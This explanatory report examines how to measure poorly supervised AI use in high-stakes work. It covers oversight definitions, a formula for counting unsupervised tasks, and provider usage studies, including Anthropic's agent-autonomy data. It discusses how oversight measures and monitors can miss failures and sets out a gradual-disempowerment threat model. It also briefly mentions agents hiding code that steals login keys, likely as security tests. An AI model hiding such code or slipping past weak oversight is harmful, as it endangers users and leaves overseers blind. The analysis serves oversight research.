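# Detecting poorly supervised AI use in high-stakes work: what the data can and cannot show

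## What is poorly supervised AI use, and why try to count it?

Poorly supervised AI use means giving an AI system a consequential task without enough human checking to catch its serious mistakes. Long before chatbots appeared, researchers worried about similar problems and spent decades studying how people monitor automated equipment in aviation, nuclear power and industry. AI use has since spread to medicine, law, finance and government, where people consult AI systems or let them act. Surveys and company records give some idea of how many people do so, but no statistic measures how much of this work goes through without adequate checking, or whether the amount is rising.

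Two invented cases show the difference such a statistic would have to detect. In the first, a clinician uses software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The draft gives a blood-thinner dose of 10 milligrams, but she checks the patient's record, sees that the dose is 5, and corrects the draft before signing it. In the second, an insurer's AI system recommends paying or refusing each of the day's 400 claims, and an employee selects them all and presses "approve". Both organisations can truthfully report that a person approves everything the AI system produces, but only the clinic is likely to notice a serious mistake.

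Both cases involve a *high-stakes task*, one in which an uncorrected error could seriously harm someone's health, liberty, money or rights, or a system many people depend on. Neither has to involve an *AI agent*, an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The insurer's system would become an agent if it sent the money itself.

*Delegation* means letting an AI system's output determine what is done, whether or not a person formally approves it. The claims office delegates even though a person clicks to approve, while the clinician mostly does not, because the patient's record determines the dose. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for cases where someone adopts an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with little independent verification, little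 comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. That definition makes weak checking part of delegation. The wider meaning also includes well-supervised delegation, which does occur.

*Human oversight* is a person's ability and effort to understand what an AI system does, notice errors and correct them in time. A person can have the ability without making enough effort, as when the claims employee knows insurance thoroughly but has four seconds per file. *Adequate oversight* is oversight likely enough to catch serious errors, given the stakes of the task. *Poorly supervised use* is delegating a high-stakes task to AI without adequate oversight, and the *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity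 of harm. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

### Control, oversight and where the person stands

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses *supervision* to mean both control and oversight, which laws and company policies often conflate. *Control* acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, for example through a programmed limit on what the system may do or a requirement that a person approve a payment before it is sent. *Oversight* is either a matter of management and policy or happens after the event, as when someone reviews the logs or hears an appeal against an automated decision. It mostly finds failures so that somebody can repair the damage or stop a repetition, and it can prevent them only by working through some control.

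Whether a person's role counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can describe the same line as one system with a person inside it (control) or as an automated system that a person checks from outside (oversight). Two firms with identical arrangements could therefore fill in a form differently, which makes their answers hard to add up. Most writers, including Gaube and colleagues, use "human oversight" broadly enough to cover both roles, and the definition above does the same.

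When the person gets to act is a more practical question for counting. In a *human in the loop* arrangement, nothing happens until a person approves it. This can stop an error before it does damage, provided the approver exercises judgment. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which the person's approval is a formality and the design leaves no real room for disagreement.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The person must understand what is happening and react in time to prevent harm, so the method cannot work for very fast processes. Manheim and Homewood also doubt that it works for AI systems that change complex software, because even the programmers often cannot foresee what a change will do.

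How well auditing afterwards, or *human after the loop*, works depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Nobody can take back a wrong dose of medicine, but a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim a month late, though the claimant may have gone without treatment in the meantime.

A program in Utah has been moving along this scale. Residents can renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot, Doctronic, which checks that a valid prescription exists and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), doctors were reviewing every refill order in the first phase, and in July the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt in March, citing side effects and drug interactions. Full automation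 would reduce human review, but whether it would leave oversight inadequate depends on how often the chatbot renews prescriptions it shouldn't and how soon anyone would find out.

Manheim and Homewood offer a rough measure of supervision that multiplies coverage (the share of cases the supervision reaches) by detection (the share of failures it notices in those cases) by remediation (the share of noticed failures it corrects). If an auditor samples half of all decisions, notices 60 per cent of the serious errors in the sample and corrects 90 per cent of those in time, the process deals with 27 per cent of serious errors. In the claims office, coverage is 100 per cent because the employee handles every file. If he notices one serious error in twenty and always fixes what he notices, the result is 5 per cent. A written policy would normally reveal coverage but not detection or remediation,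 which is one reason Manheim and Homewood hold that the mere presence of a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision.

### Why the total matters

A single failure can come to light without anyone looking for it, through an injured patient or a lawsuit, but someone has to count failures to know the total. The total matters partly because an error rate that is tolerable in one office can produce many errors across many organisations. At one serious uncaught error per thousand decisions, an office that makes 2,000 decisions a year would have two such errors, which its manager may reasonably accept. Organisations that together make ten million decisions a year would have 10,000.

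The errors may also coincide. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that if large parts of a population consult the same or similar AI systems, their decisions become correlated. They draw on earlier work on *algorithmic monoculture*, the possibility that decision-makers who share an algorithm do worse as a group even when it makes each of them individually more accurate. A hospital that tests its own AI system and finds it better than its old procedure cannot detect this. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not treat the outcome as inevitable, since using different models and asking questions in different ways could weaken the effect.

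*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that handing work to AI step by step could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction, without any AI system having planned it. Its premise is that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, some of whom can refuse. AI systems that do this work more cheaply weaken that dependence. Each firm or agency has good reasons to hand a little more work to AI, and one that insists on strict human oversight risks losing to a competitor that does not. The changes reinforce one another, as economic power gained in this way influences law and culture.

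The first part of the argument is the part relevant to measurement, and one can accept it while doubting that ending. Each worker has an incentive to check AI output less, but none of them sees the combined effect. The claims manager, for example, sees a shorter queue. Kulveit and colleagues want someone to track the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

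The inference from heavy delegation to lost influence is weak. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists "accumulated delegation" among the possible routes to permanent disempowerment, but observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. On this account, dependence amounts to disempowerment only if people also lose any realistic means of restoring their influence. A rising total of delegated work would therefore prove little by itself, but it would be more worrying alongside signs that people were losing the ability to notice mistakes and reverse course.

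The evidence about that ability is thin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6 per cent after some months of AI-assisted work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the figures for what appears to be the same study. Without AI, doctors detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the period of AI-assisted work and 22.4 per cent after it. That is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, so the effect is larger than the usual summary suggests. The study made only a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the clinics could explain the drop.

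Bengio and colleagues are much more guarded than Kulveit and colleagues about accumulation across whole societies. They accept that disruptions to individual autonomy could add up across economic, political and social systems and eventually cross some threshold. But they call these possibilities "highly speculative" and add that empirical methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking. Their writing group was familiar with the argument, since it included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Whether true or false, a hypothesis about a total will stay speculative for as long as nobody can measure the total. Even without the hypothesis, the arithmetic and the correlated errors would be reason enough to measure.

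### When less review does no harm

Withdrawing a human reviewer is not always a loss, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms, AI support cut the reading workload by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers found (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0). Sánchez also reports that cancers surfacing between screening rounds, the result that matters most for safety, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises a second screening trial, in which AI reading alone was non-inferior for cancer detection, meaning that any shortfall stayed within a margin set for the comparison. An autonomous system for diabetic eye disease also met its targets in a trial of 900 people, with no specialist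 rereading the images at the point of care.

Human review sometimes makes decisions less accurate. In an experiment described in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive, with help from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. They overruled it so often that they were right only 76 per cent of the time. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) discusses a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one example, the AI system alone scored 73 per cent, the human alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

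In a study of court work, however, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant generally outperformed both unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone, and caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Results also depend on how human and AI judgments are combined. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two procedures across ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and predictions of rearrest. Having a person and an AI system judge each case independently, with a tiebreaker for disagreements, gave better results than showing the person the AI system's advice first. So a poor result from one form of human review is weak evidence against human review in general.

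Still, the objection is right about any measure that only counts missing reviewers, since it would list the eye-screening system as a failure and the claims office as a success. Whether oversight is adequate depends on how often the system errs and how much harm the errors do. For the eye-screening system, someone had established the error rate before removing the specialist. The Swedish researchers likewise followed the women between screening rounds to see what the readers had missed. Nobody in the claims office has done anything comparable, and a good score elsewhere would not show that the system works well there. Sánchez describes a sepsis-prediction model already in clinical use that scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether AI is more reliable than people is an empirical question about a particular system in a particular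 place. Where it is more reliable, the process needs less oversight, but nobody can assume this without checking.

### Counting use without counting oversight

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that in most cases governments do not know whether courts or utility companies are using AI. It distinguishes information about who uses AI, how they use it and what harm results, and each kind is spread among different holders. Developers and cloud companies can see which businesses build on their models. Application providers hold records of what happens inside their products. People affected may know that something went wrong with a claim or a job application without knowing that an AI system was involved.

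Oversight is harder to find than any of these. Only the insurer could have evidence of whether the claims employee read the files, and it may have none. Stein and Dunlop note that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies, so a government can obtain commercial records for public statistics. But card companies routinely record payments, and an employer has no comparable reason to record how carefully someone read a page.

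Their question is from June 2024 and asks only about use. Researchers have since measured use better than reliance. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno found in June 2026 that most studies of AI advice in health, law and finance still examined intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use. They found few that observed whether people relied on the output in a consequential decision, and they judged the evidence insufficient to say how widespread such delegation is. Even an official programme can escape the notice of people who would be expected to know about it. The head of Utah's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues learned of the prescription programme from news reports of its January launch, even though the state had approved it and a doctor was reviewing every order. When an insurer's employees start approving claims in batches of 400, there is no launch for the news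 to report.

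## What would have to be measured to notice an increase?

To notice a change like the one in the claims office, someone would need three numbers for each type of high-stakes task. These are how many such tasks organisations complete in a given period (N), what share of them they delegate to AI (a), and what share of the delegated tasks get adequate oversight (q). The amount of poorly supervised use, U, is then

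U = Σ N × a × (1 − q)

where Σ means working out the product for each type of task and adding up the results. If insurers settle a million claims a year, delegate 10 per cent of them and adequately supervise 90 per cent of those, claims add 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10,000 tasks to the total.

All three numbers have to be measured. Suppose the insurers double the share they delegate to 20 per cent. If q stays at 90 per cent, poorly supervised claims double to 20,000. If the insurers hire more reviewers and q rises to 95 per cent, poorly supervised claims stay at 10,000, and if q falls to 80 per cent, they rise to 40,000. A report that AI use has doubled would be consistent with all three outcomes. N matters too, partly because cheap AI can change it. A bank that used to review each customer's credit limit once a year might start doing so every week, which would multiply U by 52 even if a and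 q stayed the same.

U counts poorly supervised tasks, not accidents, and most of those tasks may turn out fine because the AI system happened to be right. U also gives a refused cancer treatment the same weight as a wrong tax bill, unless someone weights the tasks by severity.

### How a better average can hide a worse total

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe all the tasks that AI does in an economy over two years, so N and a are already multiplied together.

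| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes tasks done by AI | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of these with adequate oversight | 90% | 85% |
| Other tasks done by AI | 980,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Share of these with adequate oversight | 70% | 75% |
| Share of all AI tasks with adequate oversight | 70.4% | 75.5% |
| U (high-stakes tasks without adequate oversight) | 2,000 | 15,000 |

U rose from 2,000 to 15,000, even though supervision, as measured by the overall share, improved by five percentage points. The overall share mostly reflects the other tasks, which make up at least 95 per cent of the total in both years and for which supervision did improve.

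Most of that rise came from volume. If oversight of high-stakes tasks had stayed at 90 per cent, U would still have reached 10,000. The fall to 85 per cent added the other 5,000. So a statistic that reported only the percentage would give little warning, even if it covered only high-stakes work. An average across all tasks can also cause false alarm. If people let AI sort more of their junk mail unchecked, overall supervision falls but U does not change.

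### Demand, capacity and achievement

The hardest part of the formula to judge is what makes oversight adequate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for companies that use AI to develop AI, but its distinctions apply to other work. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight a process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is demand minus the oversight people actually achieve, so a delegated task counts towards q if it has no gap.

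An organisation with the capacity for oversight may not achieve it, because it can decide that oversight costs too much, or neglect it. The claims employee, for example, knows insurance but has no time to read the files. Staff numbers and training certificates are easy to count, but they measure capacity rather than the oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues give a similar example from AI research. Automating routine work could free researchers to check more of what the AI systems produce, but they might spend the time making the systems more capable instead, which could increase the need for checking.

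The demand for supervision can change even if nobody changes how they review. An employee may still spend four minutes on each file after the insurer extends the system from claims for spectacles to claims for surgery. The gap between needed and actual supervision then widens because the stakes are higher. It can also narrow if a new model makes fewer mistakes.

Chan and colleagues look only at changes and don't set an absolute level of demand, because people disagree about how much cost or delay is worth accepting for safety. Calculating U requires a threshold, but a statistician interested mainly in the trend could choose a reasonable one, publish it and apply it every year. People could still dispute the level of U, but its direction would be easier to defend.

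### Rating the stakes

To count high-stakes tasks, someone first has to identify them. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has a "consequence of error" rating based on a survey question about how serious the result would usually be if a worker made a mistake that was "not easily correctable". On O\*NET's *Nurse Anesthetists* page, 81 per cent of respondents answered "extremely serious" and 15 per cent "very serious".

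The weakness is that these answers describe a whole occupation. Nurse anaesthetists keep patients' airways open, but they also read journals, clean equipment and teach students. A hospital that used AI only to summarise journals would get the same rating as one that used it to choose drugs. The file description, O\*NET's *Work Context*, lists each rating under an occupation code and has no field for individual tasks. The samples can also be small. One example entry in the description is based on 20 workers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for an answer that 17 per cent of them gave runs from about 1 to 74 per cent.

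Researchers have started to rate individual tasks. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues asked six language models to rate 609 O\*NET tasks from 27 computer occupations. The models' average ratings classed 74 tasks as high risk, 461 as medium and 74 as low. Risk varied widely within occupations. For document management specialists, the expected gains from AI exceeded the risks on most tasks, but not on monitoring document security.

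These ratings measure the extra risk from using a language model alongside an expert, not the harm a mistake could do. Six human experts agreed with 92.6 per cent of the ratings they reviewed, but they saw the models' average scores and a summary of the reasoning before giving their opinion. Experts who rated the tasks without seeing either might have agreed less often.

The same task can also matter more on one occasion than another, so *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rated the stakes of individual conversations, using a sample of 249,834 from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A language model judged whether the user could reverse the result, who would see it and how much harm an error could do, and assigned one of four levels of stakes. Of the conversations it could assess, it put 12 per cent in the top level. Among those about legal and financial guidance,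 the share was about 24 per cent, so by this standard, treating every legal or financial conversation as high-stakes would be wrong about three times in four.

This method is the closest of the three to what U requires, but its accuracy is uncertain. For each characteristic, Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations and revised the instructions until the two matched completely. They revised and tested the instructions on the same ten conversations, so the match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million.

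### Measuring delegation and autonomy

One way to estimate a, the share of tasks delegated, is to start from what AI agents could do. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate how far 18,796 O\*NET tasks could be delegated to an agent. Under *partial delegation*, the agent completes substantial steps alone, but a person still performs an essential step or reviews the work before it is used. Under *full delegation*, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. Weighting the ratings by employment in 146 countries, they estimate that tasks filling 35.2 per cent of working time could be at least partially delegated, and that tasks filling 2.5 per cent could be fully delegated.

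Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe their index as an upper bound on actual delegation, since prices, laws and habits hold adoption back. That is doubtful for poorly supervised use. They count a task as fully delegable only if an agent can do it as well as a competent worker, but an employer can also delegate tasks that the agent does badly. The index's 2.5 per cent excludes those tasks, which someone measuring U would particularly want to find.

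Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, assess an agent by reading its code without running it. They score five attributes, each at one of three levels. Two concern *impact*: the actions the agent can take and the environment it acts in. An agent that can only converse scores low, while one that can run any code on the user's machine scores high. The other three concern *oversight*: how far the developer has fixed the agent's steps in advance, how often the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

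Parts of this are easy to read from the code. AutoGen, a free framework for building agents, has three settings for human input. Under "always" the agent asks a person after every step, under "terminate" it asks only about when to stop, and under "never" it does not ask. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and gave seven the highest level of autonomy on this attribute. Their agreement across all five attributes was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.30 for the actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to assess.

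Code gives little information about the other parts of the formula. The same program might plan holidays or refuse insurance claims, and its code does not show how often anyone runs it. The claims office would score well for human involvement if its system always waited for approval, whatever the employee did before clicking. Even the setting can mislead, because in two of the ten applications, one agent consulted a person while the agents that carried out the work did not.

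Code inspection could still provide an early signal, because Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept the framework's default settings. If a popular framework changed its default from "always" to "never", oversight could fall in many applications at once. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses another kind of public evidence. It takes files on the code-sharing site GitHub that describe skills for agents and matches them to O\*NET tasks. The files cover nearly the full range of occupations, but most come from technically sophisticated early adopters, and they would not include an insurer's private system.

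### What to count

The answer also depends on what is counted. If the claims office's system makes five tool calls for each of its 400 daily claims, such as looking up the policy and checking the doctor's invoice, a day's work can be counted as 400 claims or 2,000 tool calls.

| Unit | Count in the claims office | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action (tool call) | 2,000 a day | Falls if the software needs fewer steps, even with as many claims |
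| Decision | 400 a day | Requires a record of every claim |
| Deployment | 1 | Stays at 1 if the system handles 800 claims |
| Worker | 1 | Omits how much of the person's work AI does |
| Firm | 1 | Stays at 1 if every department starts using AI |

The larger units are easier to count, usually by survey, but the counts stop showing growth in use once most people or firms use AI. They also combine very different uses. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), based on an online survey, acknowledges that its averages combine tasks with very different stakes, and notes that an AI error means something different for a surgeon than for someone drafting an internal message. It recommends collecting data on individual tasks and separating the results by stakes.

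The decision is usually the best unit for U, because the decision is what harms the claimant. Decisions are harder to count when an agent spends a day preparing a company's accounts and makes hundreds of small choices. A statistician would need a rule for whether to count that work as one decision or several hundred.

The EU has some experience of counting decisions. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Platforms also send these statements to a European Commission database, which has separate fields for whether software found the content and whether software decided what to do about it. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, used both fields. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons the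 most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content, though it covers only content moderation.

Social media platforms use a common form to submit statements about their moderation decisions to a database, but their answers are not comparable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that reported moderation ranged from mostly fully automated at TikTok to almost entirely manual at X. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their periodic transparency reports but classified none of their statements as fully automated. A similar database for insurance claims would need a stricter definition of "automated" and a field for what the human reviewer did. It would also have to include approved claims, whereas the platforms' statements cover only content and accounts they restricted.

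### Early signs and late ones

Some measurements change before U does and others long afterwards. Lawsuits are among the slowest, because someone has to suffer harm, notice it and trace it to an AI system. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures they propose are *lagging indicators*, which show automation only after it has happened, when there may be less time to respond.

*Leading indicators* such as capability tests and the delegability index move earlier, but they show only what could happen, and firms may never use the ability. A change in what a firm permits comes in between. If an insurer stops requiring its staff to open each file before approving it, U can rise the same day, while the first court case might be a year away. The rule change is therefore an early sign of harm, but only if somebody outside the insurer hears about it. It can also miss the problem altogether,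 since staff may have stopped opening the files long before the rule changed.

### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose much broader indicators, meant to show whether people are losing influence over the economy, culture and government. Most of these would measure how much AI does rather than how well anyone supervises it. For example, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. Statisticians would need a way to separate what an AI system earns from the income of the company that owns it, and the result would not distinguish a carefully supervised system from a neglected one.

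The cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content that people rather than AI systems create. Measuring it requires a reliable way to tell the two kinds of content apart. For politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Researchers could calculate this from published laws, but laws were complicated long before legislators had AI, so complexity alone wouldn't show that AI was involved. Tracking AI's role in policymaking and security agencies would require disclosures from bodies that often have reasons for secrecy.

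The share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI is closer to U. To calculate it, firms would have to agree on what counts as major, perhaps any acquisition, closure or round of redundancies above a certain cost. They would then have to record every such decision, including those made without AI. They would also need to define "primarily". An AI system might supply the figures, draw up the options or make a recommendation that the board adopts unchanged, and only the last seems a clear case. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask staff about AI's role when they sign off a major decision, but warn that staff might understate it to protect their reputations.

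Unsupervised AI spending is the only economic indicator on the list that explicitly includes oversight. Measuring it would require payment records showing whether an AI agent made each purchase and whether a person approved it. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops secure login standards, writes that today's payment infrastructure is built on the assumption that a human is present at checkout.

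AP2, an open protocol for purchases by AI agents, would supply some of the missing information. It sends the payment network and the card issuer a record of whether an agent was involved and whether the user was present. If most agents used it, card networks could add up the payments made with no person present, though they would miss payments by any agent that typed in its owner's card number. The user's presence is also an imperfect sign of supervision. A manager who limits an agent to £50 a day and one approved supplier may be absent from every purchase and still have more control than one who approves each purchase without looking at the price.

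## What do AI companies' own usage records reveal?

AI companies can see much of what people do with their products. When an insurer's software sends a claim to a model for assessment, the request, the answer and any instructions the insurer has written for the model pass through the provider's computers. Records of these exchanges are more direct evidence than a survey, which relies on employees' memories. But they cover only the exchange with the AI system. They omit every claim that staff settled without AI, so they cannot show what share of claims the insurer delegates. They also rarely show what an employee did with the answer.

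### How a provider studies conversations without reading them

Many of these exchanges are private, so providers have built tools that analyse them without staff reading them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes one such tool, Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. A study of how people use Claude for insurance work would go roughly like this:

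1. The tool draws a random sample of conversations, about 250,000 in each of the studies that Anthropic recently ran for outside researchers.
2. Claude goes through each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions written by the researchers, such as what task the user is working on. Ordinary code can answer some questions, such as how many messages the person sent.
3. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It sorts open-ended answers into groups with similar meanings, and Claude writes a short description of each group, perhaps "checking medical invoices against policy limits".
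4. The tool drops any group that contains too few conversations or accounts, or merges it with others, so that a description cannot point to one person.
5. Staff check the descriptions for privacy problems. The researchers then receive the descriptions and totals, but never the conversations.

Mistakes by the model are hard to catch because nobody can compare the results with the conversations behind them. When Anthropic checked the method by hand, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly match the description of their group. That check covered questions about topics, but not about how the model behaved or how the user felt. A question about whether someone supervised the work would need a separate check.

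The wording of the questions also affects the results. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and offer no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Asking how the user checked the answer could likewise lead Claude to describe checking that never happened. The descriptions also tend to exaggerate problems. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and it advises researchers not to use the groups to estimate how common a harm is.

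Researchers can test their questions on public conversations first, but questions that work there may not work on a company's own records. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read themselves. People in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's usage data.

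### Anthropic's study of agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the provider study most directly relevant to supervision. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which customers' own software uses to access Claude, and records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The API calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine each one only on its own, with the instructions and conversation that preceded it. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

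Claude rated each API call from 1 to 10 for risk (how much harm could follow if something went wrong) and for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be acting). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The vast majority of calls were low-risk, and few groups combined high risk with high autonomy. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the scores and uses them only to compare actions, so the 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading does not mean that a bad trade would lose little money.

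Claude also classified the calls in other ways:

| Apparent feature of the tool call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% |
| A person is involved, among the simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person is involved, among highly complex tasks | 67% |
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% |
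| The work is software engineering | Nearly 50% |

Anthropic suggests that people are less involved in complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because these tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. But complex tasks are not always high-stakes, and simple ones can be. Anthropic's examples of complex tasks include writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Refusing a cancer treatment because the patient's insurance policy has expired might be a very simple task, and we cannot tell how closely anyone checks it from the gap in involvement between 87 and 67 per cent.

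The Claude Code records contain more direct evidence of what users do. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

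Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and if it is true, counting approvals alone exaggerates the loss of oversight. But interruptions are an uncertain sign of good oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent, while in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they step in with context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns. The interruption rate does not show how often the agent makes mistakes, so it cannot establish whether users catch most of them or only a few.

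The comparison also doesn't prove that experience changes people's habits. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Claude also stopped on its own to consult the user, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic regards these stops as an important form of oversight. But an agent has no reason to ask when it is confident in a wrong answer, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

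Two measures of change over time are also hard to interpret. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled, perhaps because the new users used Claude Code differently. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less supervision, but Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

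### How the claims office would look in the records

Suppose the claims office's system runs on Claude. If the insurer writes in its instructions that an employee approves each recommendation, Claude might classify the calls as having both a safeguard and human involvement, even though he spends four seconds on each file. If the insurer doesn't mention him, the same calls might count as having no person involved. The clinic's calls could count that way too, because the clinician compares the draft note with the patient's record in other software. API records might therefore show no difference between the claims office and the clinic, or even make the claims office look better supervised.

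Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand. When Claude recorded that no person was involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes recorded a person where there was none, partly because an agent may be moderating or analysing a message that someone wrote for another purpose. Anthropic therefore describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. That bound covers only involvement visible in the records, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may review the work later, where it cannot see them. The true share of calls that a person checks at some point could therefore be above or below 73 per cent. The study does not estimate the share that someone checks *adequately*.

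Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions. The claims system makes five calls per claim, and perhaps only the last records a refusal. The first four look harmless, although a mistake in any of them could make the refusal wrongful. Without links between the calls, nobody can count the refusals or tell whether a person stepped in before the last call.

Counting calls also gives more weight to work with many steps, and very little to agents that make a single consequential decision. Suppose a programming agent makes 190 calls under close supervision, while ten payment agents make one unsupervised call each. A person is involved in 95 per cent of the calls, even though ten of the 11 agents have no supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work such as repeated file edits, which probably helps to explain software's large share.

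Some of the most alarming calls may not be real work. Among Anthropic's examples, the group with the highest risk score was agents hiding code that steals login keys, and Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests. It also could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. A company that tests its agents thoroughly before using them could therefore appear more dangerous than one that skips the tests.

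The privacy rules can hide the uses that matter most here. Anthropic leaves out any group of calls that comes from too few customers, even if those customers make many calls. If only one government agency used Claude to decide disability benefits, that use might never appear as a group, however many people it affected. The calls would presumably still count towards overall figures such as the 73 per cent, but readers would not know that an agency was using Claude this way.

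This blind spot may grow. Anthropic's August appendix describes an audit in which the company had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the groups it planned to publish. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which is reasonable protection for users but will also hide more rare uses.

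Even accurate shares would not reveal the total, since irreversible actions could multiply along with traffic while their share stayed at 0.8 per cent.

### Topics, automation and workload

Several other provider studies describe what people use AI for. One of them, Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), analysed 200,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. It separated the *user goal*, what the person wants to achieve, from the *AI action*, what the chatbot does. When someone wants help printing a document, the goal is to operate office equipment and the action is to train someone to use it. In 40 per cent of conversations, the user goal and the AI action had no work activities in common.

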